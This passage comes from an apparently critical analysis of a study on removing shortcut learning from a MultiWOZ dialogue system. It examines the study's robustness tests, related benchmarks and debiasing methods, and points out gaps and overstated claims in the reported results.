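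### Phrases that training rarely contained

The second test uses a new split of MultiWOZ. Yang and colleagues divided the data by phrase frequency:

1. Collect the trigrams from the whole dataset and drop those that occur fewer than ten times.
2. Label the most frequent 70% of the remaining trigrams "train" and the other 30% "test".
3. Put each instance on the side that most of its trigrams belong to. Ties go to training.

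This lowered the phrase overlap between the two sides from 82.75% to 51.2%. They then retrained all the systems on the new training side.

The rule labels all the most frequent phrases "train", and the remedy's frequency criterion is certain to select those same phrases for deletion. Because they appear less often in the test data, a system that relies on them is at a disadvantage, while one that has learned to ignore them should lose little. The split is therefore a reasonable test of whether a system needs frequent phrases, but it favors this remedy.

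Removing a cue gives weaker evidence of shortcut learning than making it misleading. If "I need to" disappears from a request for Ely, a system that depends on the phrase loses a clue, but nothing suggests Cambridge instead. The split also makes ordinary ways of stating a request, such as "a cheap hotel" and "in the centre", rarer in the test data, because they are frequent phrases too. A system can therefore do worse because the request is worded in an unfamiliar way.

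The test side may also differ in content. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. If trigrams followed the same law and 10,000 of them occurred at least ten times, the 3,000 labelled "test" would account for only about 4% of all occurrences. The real share is probably higher, because trigrams are spread more evenly than single words. Still, an instance in which most phrases are rare would be unusual, and it might also involve rarer places and names. A system that favours common entities would then do badly even if it never relied on stock phrases.

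Yang and colleagues report the overlap but not the size of each side of the split or the mix of entities in it. They also do not say whether the rule assigns whole conversations or single turns. If it assigns turns, parts of one conversation can end up on both sides, and a system may already have seen the right hotel in an earlier turn. Comparing the results with those from a random split with the same sizes and a similar mix of entities would show how much of the difficulty comes from the phrases.

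### New domains and new datasets

In the third test, Yang and colleagues trained on three of four domains (restaurants, hotels, attractions and trains) and tested on the fourth. A system that has learned to repeat the area the user asked for should be able to do so for restaurants even if it was trained only on hotels.

Each domain has its own names, which complicates the test. Yang and colleagues built the list of possible entities from the training domains and ignored any entity that occurred only in the test domain. They did this for every system, arguing that none had a vector for an entity it had never seen. This leaves only values that several domains share, such as areas, price ranges, days and times.

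Suppose a system was trained without restaurant data, and the reference reply is "Saffron House is a cheap restaurant in the centre" (the restaurant's name is invented). The system can produce "cheap" and "centre" but not "Saffron House". If ignoring an entity means leaving it out of the score, the system can reach an entity F1 of 100%. If it means only that no system can predict the name, the name still counts as missed, and the highest possible F1 is 80%.

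The study does not specify which meaning applies. It attributes the low scores on trains to the domain's 2,462 train codes, such as "tr6161". This suggests that the codes were counted as missed, since codes left out of the scoring could hardly have lowered the score. If so, each domain's maximum score would depend on how many of its entities occur elsewhere, and scores from different domains would not be comparable.

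On either reading, a system gets no credit for finding a suitable restaurant, which is the main thing the user wants. The rule also removes the main advantage of systems like GLMP, which copy entities from the database instead of choosing from a fixed list. Some shortcuts also still work in the new domain. Users open with the same stock phrases whether they want a hotel or a restaurant, and "centre" is a plausible answer for both, so a system that overuses "centre" could appear to have transferred a general skill.

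About two thirds of MultiWOZ conversations span several domains, as when a user books a hotel and then asks for a restaurant nearby. Yang and colleagues do not explain whether they removed such conversations, cut them into parts, or left some restaurant turns in the training data.

In the fourth test, systems trained on MultiWOZ answered users from two other datasets, SMD and SGD. Eric and colleagues collected SMD, which contains in-car conversations about navigation, weather and calendars. SGD is the Schema-Guided dataset, from which Qian and colleagues took their unfamiliar names. It has no database, so Yang and colleagues instead used the results its services returned during each conversation.

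This is the largest change of the four and the hardest to interpret. Cambridge hotels and train codes don't help answer a driver's request for a petrol station, and the rule about unseen entities applies here too. The shared entities may be little more than days, times and a few common words. No system exceeded an entity F1 of 12 on SGD, and the study does not report how many of SGD's entities were in the systems' lists. One system could score higher than another because it uses the request better or because it is better at guessing a few common values. The score for always giving the most common shared value would help distinguish these two explanations.

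### Tests that keep track of meaning

Other researchers had already built tests for MultiWOZ that control what each change does to the request. Liu and colleagues tested language understanding, the step in which a system turns the user's latest message into a domain, an intention and a set of slots and values. Their toolkit, LAUG, changes messages in four ways:

- **Word edits.** The program replaces, inserts, swaps or deletes words but never touches a slot's value, so "I want to go to Cambridge" keeps its destination. A separate edit replaces "Cambridge" with "Liverpool" and updates the label to match.
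- **Paraphrase.** A language model writes a new message from the intended meaning. The program restores any value that the model altered and rejects messages with missing or extra information.
- **Speech recognition.** The program turns the text into speech and back, so that "for 3 people" may become "free people". Labels change where the values do.
- **Disfluency.** The program adds pauses, repetitions and corrections, such as "to Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge".

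Annotators checked 1,000 messages of each kind. They found at least 95% of each kind appropriate and nearly 97% or more correctly labeled.

*RADDLE* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2020) tests dialogue systems on user messages that crowd workers paraphrased, lengthened, shortened or rewrote with typing errors. The workers had to keep every slot value unchanged. The benchmark also includes speech-recognition errors. Each system had only 50 training examples per domain, which makes this setting harder than ordinary MultiWOZ.

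*CoCo* (Li, Yavuz and colleagues, 2020) changes the user's goal by dropping, replacing or adding requirements, then has a language model write a message that expresses the new goal. One filter removes messages that leave out a required value, and another uses a BERT classifier to remove messages that mention a slot outside the goal. In a human check of 100 turns for each setting, between 96% and 99% of the new messages matched their labels. Only 85% of the original human messages did, because MultiWOZ contains annotation errors.

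The table gives results from the three studies. BERT's score is F1 for identifying the meaning of the message. The other scores are joint goal accuracy, the share of turns in which the model gets every requirement right. SOLOIST is a dialogue model built on GPT-2, and TRADE is a tracker that can copy values from the conversation.

| Study and change | System | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
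| Liu and colleagues: word edits | BERT | 93.4 | 91.0 |
| Paraphrase | BERT | 93.4 | 88.5 |
| Disfluency | BERT | 93.4 | 86.0 |
| Speech-recognition errors | BERT | 93.4 | 82.4 |
| Peng and colleagues: paraphrase | SOLOIST | 53.2 | 40.3 |
| More words | SOLOIST | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Fewer words | SOLOIST | 53.2 | 37.2 |
| Speech-recognition errors | SOLOIST | 53.2 | 36.8 |
| Typing errors | SOLOIST | 53.2 | 22.7 |
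| Li and colleagues: new values in rare combinations | TRADE | 49.4 | 18.6 |

Word edits that left the values unchanged did little harm to BERT. Paraphrasing also did little harm in the study by Li and colleagues, where translating messages into German and back lowered the scores of three trackers by at most two percentage points. But one of those trackers, SimpleTOD, lost 60% of its entity F1 when Yang and colleagues paraphrased sentences with nlpaug.

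The two results are not strictly comparable, because Li and colleagues scored the record of the user's requirements, while Yang and colleagues scored the entities in the reply. Li and colleagues also rejected translations that lost a value, and kept the original message if none passed. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that some of the drop in Yang and colleagues' scores came from requests that nlpaug had damaged.

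TRADE's much larger loss comes from changes that should alter the answer. Its score of 18.6% is close to the 13.8% it would get from turns in which the user states no new requirement alone. MultiWOZ users rarely give a food type and a number of people in one message, so the ordinary test set contains few such requests. But a tracker that fails on them is not necessarily following an irrelevant cue. When Li and colleagues added similar messages to the training data, the accuracy of another tracker, TripPy, rose from 35.5% to 56.2% on the changed test and from 61.3% to 62.6% on the original, so much of the weakness probably came from a lack of examples.

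The LAUG results also show that robustness is specific to the kinds of change a model was trained on. Training on three kinds of altered message gave BERT almost no protection against a fourth, speech-recognition errors. BERT scored 89.9 on those errors when Liu and colleagues added all four kinds to the training data, but 83.5 when they left out the messages with speech-recognition errors. Its scores on the other three tests barely changed.

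Artificial changes can also be too easy. Liu and colleagues asked people to speak 240 requests in their own words and ran the recordings through speech recognition. BERT scored 65.2 on these, well below its scores on all four artificial tests. Training on artificially altered messages raised this score to only 69.1, but raised the average on the artificial tests to 91.1. Real requests often combine several difficulties, and people used more varied expressions than the dataset contains.

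The choice of score also affects the conclusion. Peng and colleagues replaced 80% of the hotel test messages with versions that contained typing errors. SOLOIST still wrote fluent replies, but the share of conversations in which it offered a suitable hotel fell from 71% to 46.5%. Its BLEU score fell only from 10.2 to 9.6.

### Simulated users and altered tasks

All these tests replay recorded conversations, so a system's replies don't affect what the user says next. Researchers now often use a language model to simulate the user instead. Chalamalasetti and colleagues gave these simulated users goals from MultiWOZ 2.2 and counted how often a system completed the right booking.

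The result depended on which model played the user. A system that ran on a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, completed 42% of bookings when a Llama model with 1 billion parameters played the user, and 100% when one with 70 billion did. Chalamalasetti and colleagues call the gap between a system's best and worst results its user-simulator spread, which here is 0.58. They recommend testing with several simulated users and reporting the spread.

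A system can have a small spread and still have a low success rate. One modular system had a spread of only 0.30, but it completed 23% of bookings with the least helpful simulated user and 53% with the most helpful. Chalamalasetti and colleagues therefore advise reading the spread together with the overall success rate. A large spread is also ambiguous, because a very weak simulated user may never provide the details that any system would need to make the right booking.

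They also wrote new goals. The Qwen system completed 64% of bookings when the goals combined requirements in unfamiliar but realistic ways, compared with 71% on the MultiWOZ goals. It completed 18% when the goals were absurd, such as travelling to London by dragon. Some of these failures came from sensible behaviour. When a user asked for a table for −2 people, systems often treated the number as a typing error and the simulated user accepted the correction, but the booking was still scored against the original −2.

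Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, studied difficult users more systematically. They had GPT-5.4 classify 1,000 real conversations with chatbots, and it found that in 22.6% of them users did things like leave out details, contradict themselves or change the goal. They then wrote 234 tasks for agents that use software tools, each with one cooperative user and six difficult ones. GPT-5.4 did best of the 19 models they tested, completing 37.3% of tasks.

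Performance fell most when users left out essential details. The five proprietary models in the main group completed 42.9% of tasks with cooperative users, 39.3% when the goal changed, and 23.5% when essential details were missing. A language model wrote the difficult users' messages, and *Beyond Ideal Instruction* acknowledges that these may not capture how people really behave.

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) altered one part of an agent's task at a time: the user's message, the written procedure, the context from earlier work, or the description of the tools. For each part, it removed information, added irrelevant information or inserted an error, giving 12 kinds of change. A second language model checked that every altered task kept its goal and still had a solution.

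Their treatment of missing information avoids the problem with "moderately". If an edit removes information the agent needs, the simulated user supplies it only when the agent asks. In one task about a company takeover, the edit removed a figure needed to calculate the value of the deal. The right answer stayed the same, but the agent could reach it only by asking. *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, by contrast, criticises models for relying on users to clarify instead of working out missing details from the context. The right behaviour depends on whether the context contains the missing details, so a benchmark has to establish this for every example.

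Xu and colleagues tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. On professional work in finance, consulting and law, the average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0. On tasks with everyday software, it fell from 25.0 to 18.4. A model's original score was a poor predictor of how much it lost. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both started at 64.0 on the professional tasks, but Hunyuan lost 15.5% of its score and Qwen lost 43.1%.

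Giving Hunyuan a false description of a tool lowered its success rate by 21 percentage points, while removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered it by about five. The false description was the hardest change to notice because, unlike a missing tool, it doesn't produce an error that the agent can see.

Xu and colleagues also read all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved the original task but failed the altered one. In 27 of them, the model never flagged a possible problem, and in 13 its first error was to accept a false value and carry it forward. The model ran each version only once, so it might have failed some of these tasks on a second attempt even without the change. Repeated runs of the original tasks would show how many of the 30 failures the changes caused.

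## What the two remedies achieved, separately and together

Contrastive training and adversarial filtering each lower entity F1 by more than five points on ordinary MultiWOZ dialogues, but each raises it on every robustness test, and using both raises it most. The table gives Yang and colleagues' averages over five runs. The contrastive column is for their most successful way of choosing phrases, and the filtering column is for a model without contrastive training.

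| Test | Undebiased | Contrastive | Filtering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MultiWOZ | 36.74 | 31.50 | 31.35 | 30.98 |
| Words paraphrased | 11.33 | 29.15 | 27.22 | 29.89 |
| Words deleted | 12.67 | 28.13 | 26.51 | 29.28 |
| Sentences paraphrased | 15.01 | 28.95 | 26.04 | 29.20 |
| Sentence inserted | 16.47 | 23.96 | 21.30 | 28.69 |
| Unseen phrases | 15.82 | 26.42 | 20.26 | 29.80 |
| New domain: restaurants | 14.95 | 23.14 | 21.30 | 25.13 |
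| New domain: hotels | 5.80 | 18.01 | 15.26 | 23.86 |
| New domain: attractions | 10.31 | 19.61 | 16.76 | 21.37 |
| New domain: trains | 3.77 | 12.48 | 10.86 | 14.43 |
| New dataset: SMD | 13.57 | 21.80 | 20.44 | 23.79 |
| New dataset: SGD | 6.06 | 11.23 | 9.73 | 11.41 |

When nlpaug paraphrases words in the users' messages, the model with neither remedy keeps 31% of its ordinary score and the model with both keeps 96%. SimpleTOD, the strongest of the four rival systems, scores slightly below the model with neither remedy on every test, so dividing the work between GPT-2 and BERT does not by itself make a system robust.

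In the preprint, Yang and colleagues also give standard deviations for the last seven tests in the table. None is above 0.8 points for these four models, so differences between training runs cannot explain the gains over the undebiased model. Scores on trains and on SGD are still low, though, with even the combined model below 15.

### Which phrases to remove

Jensen-Shannon divergence was the best way to choose phrases. It ranked first on all eleven robustness tests, with mutual information second and frequency third. Its lead over mutual information ranged from 0.3 points on paraphrased words to 5.2 on unseen phrases. Yang and colleagues conclude that finding shortcuts requires the entity labels and a comparison of inputs with and without each phrase.

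On the ordinary test the order is reversed, with frequency scoring 32.20, mutual information 31.86 and divergence 31.50. The differences are small, but they are consistent with divergence removing more phrases that help to predict the answer. Some of those phrases could be parts of the request, such as "arrive in cambridge".

The three lists also remove different amounts of text. The most frequent tenth of trigrams probably covers a large part of every message, while a divergence list may consist largely of phrases that occur only once or twice. With the frequency list, BERT may have had to match each input with a copy missing most of its words. Yang and colleagues do not report how much text each list deletes, so divergence could score better because it chooses better phrases or because it deletes fewer words. Deleting the same number of words with each list would separate these two explanations.

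### How much the models lose when messages change

Yang and colleagues write that the debiased models lose only "2-3 points" of F1 and BLEU on altered messages. The table gives the actual losses in entity F1, relative to each model's score on the ordinary test.

| Model | Words paraphrased | Words deleted | Sentences paraphrased | Sentence inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undebiased | 25.41 | 24.07 | 21.73 | 20.27 |
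| Contrastive, frequency | 4.35 | 5.54 | 5.76 | 12.30 |
| Contrastive, mutual information | 3.02 | 4.88 | 4.72 | 8.26 |
| Contrastive, divergence | 2.35 | 3.37 | 2.55 | 7.54 |
| Filtering | 4.13 | 4.84 | 5.31 | 10.05 |
| Both | 1.09 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 2.29 |

The combined model does slightly better than the claim in the text. The best contrastive model roughly fits the claim on three of the tests but loses 7.5 points when nlpaug inserts a sentence. The other single-remedy models lose between 8 and 12 points on that test.

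The debiased models score lowest on sentence insertion, which Yang and colleagues call the most challenging of the four changes. But the undebiased model and all four rival systems score highest on it, perhaps because it leaves the user's original words in place. Contrastive training gives BERT practice with missing words but not with extra ones, which could explain why the contrastive models do poorly on insertion. It doesn't explain why filtering, which uses no shortened copies, has the same weakness.

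The text also overstates the drop in BLEU, which it gives as 10 points "for most systems". Only SimpleTOD and the undebiased model lose about that much. The other three start at 7.01 or lower and lose at most one point.

It is unclear why the combined model's scores stay stable. Randomly deleting words often removes part of the request, yet it lowers the model's score by only 1.7 points. The model may recover the missing details from the rest of the conversation, because nlpaug left the clerks' earlier replies unchanged, or it may have made little use of the users' words in the first place. Testing it with all the users' messages removed would show which explanation is right.

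### The cost on ordinary dialogues

On the ordinary test, the combined model scores 5.76 points, or 16%, lower than the undebiased model, and it also scores below GLMP, DF-Net and SimpleTOD. In the abstract, Yang and colleagues write that their approach "works exceptionally well" in the robustness tests, and in the limitations section they describe the loss on ordinary dialogues as slight.

They suggest that discarding frequent phrases may also discard useful information. This could account for the contrastive models' losses, but it is a less likely reason for the filtered model's loss of 5.39 points, because that model never learned to ignore phrases. A likelier reason is that the ordinary test data have the same uneven distribution of entities as the unfiltered training data. A model trained on fewer examples of "centre" and "cambridge" will predict them less often, although those predictions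 are often right on this test.

Contrastive training alone lowers the score by 5.24 points and filtering alone lowers it by 5.39, but the two together lower it by only 5.76. If each remedy removed different useful information, the combined drop should be closer to ten points. Both may therefore remove much the same thing, such as a tendency to guess common entities.

Another possible common cause is that the debiased models lacked the masked-word training that the undebiased model had. The contrastive models did not have it, but Yang and colleagues do not make clear whether the filtered model did. If it did not, the lack of this training could explain part of the loss.

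Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often users depart from the language of the training data. Suppose a share *q* of conversations resemble the test with paraphrased words and the rest resemble the ordinary test. Treating F1 as if it could be averaged in this way, the combined model does better overall if

$$18.56\,q > 5.76\,(1-q)$$

which is true when *q* is above 24%. Using the scores for sentence insertion instead raises the threshold to 32%. A developer who expects fewer unusual conversations than that would do better with the undebiased model, at least by this measure.

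The ordinary test may be too easy. *CoPrUS* (2024) points out that MultiWOZ conversations contain almost no miscommunication, although several crowd workers contributed to each one. Real users misunderstand systems and correct them, so a model that scores well on this test may not perform as well in real use.

### Keeping accuracy while removing a shortcut

Some loss may be unavoidable, because a shortcut really does help on data where it still holds. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derive its effect for a yes-or-no question. They assume that the shortcut feature *s* is independent of the relevant content once the answer *Y* is known. Let *f*\*(*x*) be the probability of "yes" based on the relevant content alone. The log-odds of a model trained on the biased data are then

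$$\text{logit}\, f^*(x) + \lambda(s), \qquad \lambda(s) = \log \frac{P(s \mid Y=1)}{P(s \mid Y=0)}$$

where logit *p* = log[*p*/(1 − *p*)].

Suppose "I need to" occurs in 30 of the 45 instances where the answer is "cambridge" and in 10 of the 55 where it is not. The ratio of these two rates is 3.67, so λ = log 3.67, or 1.30. If the request alone gives Cambridge a probability of 50%, adding the phrase raises it to 79%. This shift makes the model more accurate on similar data than one that ignores the phrase, but less accurate on data where "I need to" usually precedes Ely.

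Other losses of accuracy are avoidable. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) examined methods that reduce the weight of examples a biased model can solve. They found that most of the lost accuracy came from those examples, because their low weight gave the main model little training signal to learn them. Adding the biased model back restored accuracy on ordinary test data, but also brought back the failures on HANS, the test of sentence pairs with many words in common.

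Their alternative, confidence regularization, keeps every example but teaches the model to be less certain about the easy ones:

1. Train a teacher model in the ordinary way and record its probability *pⱼ* for each label *j*.
2. Train a biased model that receives only the suspect features. Let *β* be the probability it gives to the right label.
3. Flatten the teacher's probabilities according to *β*.
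4. Train a new model to reproduce the flattened probabilities.

For *K* labels, the flattened probability of label *j* is

$$q_j = \frac{p_j^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{\,1-\beta}}$$

If the teacher gives three labels probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, a *β* of 0.2 lowers the first to 83% and a *β* of 0.8 lowers it to 47%. At a *β* of 1, all three labels are equally likely.

On the inference dataset MNLI, this method kept BERT's accuracy at 84.3% and raised its accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1%. Reweighting the examples gave almost the same HANS score, 69.2%, but lowered MNLI test accuracy by 1.6 points. Utama and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately. Training on the teacher's unflattened probabilities gave 64.4% on HANS, and weighting the examples without using the teacher's full probabilities gave 65.3%, so the method needed both parts to reach 69.1%.

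Flattening did not prevent the loss of accuracy on Quora Question Pairs, a dataset of question pairs labelled as duplicates or non-duplicates. Accuracy on the duplicates fell from 88.4% to 85.0%. The biased model had classified almost 80% of the training examples correctly from word overlap alone, and it gave the right answer a probability above 80% for 53% of them, compared with 12% on MNLI. Flattening therefore left most examples with nearly equal probabilities for the two labels, and the new model could learn little from them.

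MultiWOZ may be closer to the Quora dataset than to MNLI, because its requests and entities repeat so often. But confidence regularization would suit Yang and colleagues' entity predictor, which is a classifier. A small model given only the suspect phrases could supply *β*. The predictor would still learn from every conversation, including those that filtering deletes.

Matton and colleagues instead remove the shortcut after training. Their method edits the input into one version for each value of the shortcut, then takes a weighted average of the model's predictions for those versions. In a booking dialogue, it could average the predictions for "I need to find a cheap hotel" and "I'm looking for a cheap hotel".

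The tests used six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. One task was to judge whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct. Each input ended with an opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct", which was strongly associated with the right answer in training, but the association was reversed in the test. The models' average AUC was 0.062 without the method, far worse than guessing, and 0.725 with it. Models trained on balanced data, in which opinions and answers were unrelated, scored 0.688.

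Those figures are for models trained to predict both the input text and the label. When the models learned to predict only the label, the method scored 0.676 and balanced training scored 0.791. The method also requires someone to know what the shortcut is. These tests do not measure how much it lowers performance on data where the shortcut still works.

Training a model on balanced MultiWOZ dialogues, in which "I need to" is equally common with every destination, would show how accurate it can be when the phrase cannot help. If that model scored well above 31 on the ordinary test, some of the combined model's loss of accuracy would be avoidable.

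*CURE* (2025) presents a lighter method with an adjustable balance between robustness and accuracy. On film and business reviews, it reports out-of-distribution gains of up to 5 points in accuracy and 10 in F1 over its baselines. Yang and colleagues' filter could also be adjusted, for instance by changing its 0.75 deletion threshold, but they report results for only one setting.

### Why BLEU recovers too

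Yang and colleagues debiased only BERT, not GPT-2, which generates the wording of the replies. Even so, BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, also recovers. With paraphrased words, BLEU falls from 21.05 to 10.99 for the undebiased model, but only from 19.26 to 19.01 for the combined model.

Choosing better entities can raise BLEU because the scored replies contain the chosen entities, not placeholders. For example, one wrong word in the middle of a twelve-word reply that otherwise matches the reference lowers BLEU from 100 to 73.5, because the mismatch affects one of the 12 single words, two of the 11 word pairs, three of the 10 three-word sequences and four of the 9 four-word sequences.

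A rough calculation suggests that the fall in correct entities may not fully explain the fall in BLEU. Suppose every reply has twelve words, including two single-word entities spaced well apart. If the share of correct entities falls from 37% to 11%, as entity F1 does, and the other words match as often as before, BLEU should fall from 21.05 to about 15.7. The undebiased model's actual score is almost five points below that. Multi-word names would make the expected fall larger, so the calculation does not prove that something else is involved.

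Worse wording from GPT-2 after paraphrasing probably doesn't explain the rest of the undebiased model's loss. It should also have hurt the combined model, whose replies also come from a GPT-2 without debiasing, but that model loses only 0.25 points.

The gains on different tests are also hard to reconcile. The table compares the combined model with the undebiased one.

| Test | Gain in entity F1 | Gain in BLEU |
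|---|---|---|
| Words paraphrased | 18.56 | 8.02 |
| Unseen phrases | 13.98 | 7.69 |
| New domain: hotels | 18.06 | 2.02 |
| New dataset: SMD | 10.22 | 3.80 |

Entity scores rise by nearly the same amount in both tests, but BLEU rises by eight points on paraphrased words and only two on hotels. This could happen if GPT-2's replies about an unfamiliar domain share little wording with the reference, because a correct entity would then complete fewer matching word sequences.

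Scoring the delexicalised responses, before BERT fills the placeholders, would show whether the improvement comes entirely from debiasing the entity predictor. If all the models share the same GPT-2, these scores must be identical. Any difference would mean that the models also write replies differently, and that part of the improvement comes from this.

### Do the remedies complement each other?

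Yang and colleagues conclude that contrastive training and filtering complement each other, because the combined model does best on every robustness test. Its lead over contrastive training alone is 5.85 points on hotels and 4.73 on inserted sentences, but only 0.25 on paraphrased sentences and 0.18 on SGD. The standard deviations on SGD are 0.14 and 0.21, so filtering may have added nothing there.

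If the remedies corrected separate faults, their gains over the undebiased model should roughly add up. They nearly do on inserted sentences, where contrastive training gains 7.49 points, filtering 4.83 and the combination 12.22, and on unseen phrases, where the gains are 10.60, 4.44 and 13.98. On the new domains and datasets, the combined gain is only 61% to 83% of the sum, which suggests that the remedies partly correct the same fault. For paraphrased words, F1 would reach 45 if the gains added up fully. That is well above any model's ordinary score, so this test is weak evidence of whether the effects are separate.

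The preprint reports the unseen-phrase results by domain. Adding filtering to contrastive training raised entity F1 from 27.07 to 40.07 for attractions and from 14.72 to 22.59 for hotels, but lowered it from 28.46 to 27.51 for restaurants. Contrastive training with the frequency list lowered the score for attractions from 23.16 to 20.82, which contradicts Yang and colleagues' statement in both versions that debiasing brought improvement "over all domains".

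In the preprint, Yang and colleagues also suggest why combining the remedies helps. They argue that contrastive training causes underfitting, meaning the model fails to learn even its training data well, and that filtering corrects this. Their evidence is a column of scores headed "Training F1".

| Model | Test F1 on unseen phrases | "Training F1" |
|---|---|---|
| Undebiased | 15.82 | 14.49 |
| Contrastive, frequency | 20.33 | 9.65 |
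| Contrastive, mutual information | 21.25 | 13.72 |
| Contrastive, divergence | 26.42 | 15.64 |
| Filtering | 20.26 | 14.22 |
| Both | 29.80 | 15.72 |

The scores do not support Yang and colleagues' argument about underfitting. Adding filtering to the best contrastive model raises its training score by only 0.08, less than the combined model's standard deviation of 0.28. It also widens the gap between test and training scores, which they treat as the sign of underfitting, from 10.8 points to 14.1. The best contrastive model also has a higher training score than the undebiased model, which they do not consider underfitted.

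The column label "Training" may be a mistake for "Train", although the caption and the text both describe the scores as results on the training data. Models usually score higher on their training data than on new data, so it would be very surprising if the undebiased model scored 14.49 on its training dialogues and 36.74 on ordinary test dialogues. The three preceding columns are for restaurants, hotels and attractions, and the fourth domain in these experiments is trains.

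The overall scores do not settle this. The undebiased model's four columns average 16.09, close to its overall score of 15.82, as expected if they covered the four domains. The combined model's columns average 26.47, but its overall score is 29.80. A simple average need not match the overall score, because the domains contain different numbers of entities, but the gap should not differ so much between models. On either reading, the column does not show that filtering cured underfitting.

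The published version omits the column, the argument, the standard deviations and the other per-domain scores on this test. It keeps the conclusion that the remedies are complementary, but the only evidence left for it is the combined model's higher scores.

When Yang and colleagues add filtering, they also freeze BERT, which keeps it from relearning the stock phrases. The combined model might score better for that reason, even if removing easy instances contributes nothing.

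These controls would show whether filtering adds something of its own:

- **Freezing without filtering.** Freeze the contrastively trained BERT and train a new linear layer on all the instances. If this model matches the combined one, the benefit comes from freezing.
- **Random and class-balanced subsets.** Train the same linear layer on subsets of the filtered size to check whether the filter's choice of instances matters.
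- **The same preparation for every model.** Give the undebiased and filtered models identical masked-word training, then compare them with and without filtering.
- **Separate scores for common and rare entities.** If filtering helps by making BERT's classifier learn rarer entities, most of its gain should come from them.
- **A comparison of individual answers.** If the remedies correct different faults, the contrastive and filtered models should get different examples right, and the combined model should get most of both sets right.
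- **Real training scores.** Measure entity F1 on the full training set for every model, with the same instances each time. This would test the underfitting explanation directly.

### Replications and later work

Brief searches up to December 2026 found no replication of the study, no independent check of its code and no later paper that reuses the combined method. The published paper gives a web address for the source code, which might clarify details that are unclear in the text, such as whether the filtered model had masked-word training.

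*Less is More* (2023) studies spurious correlations in open-domain dialogue, where conversations are not limited to set tasks. It treats the correlation between a reply and an earlier utterance as spurious if the utterance did not directly lead to the reply. To test the chatbots BlenderBot and DialoGPT, it presents a small collection of conversations with causal graphs that record which utterances directly led to each reply. Its method looks for causes among whole utterances, whereas Yang and colleagues look for suspect phrases within them.

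*DBR*, by Li and colleagues, is closer to the contrastive remedy, but it compares the model's predictions instead of its representations, and its tasks are classification rather than dialogue. Its results therefore support a similar idea but do not confirm the MultiWOZ scores.
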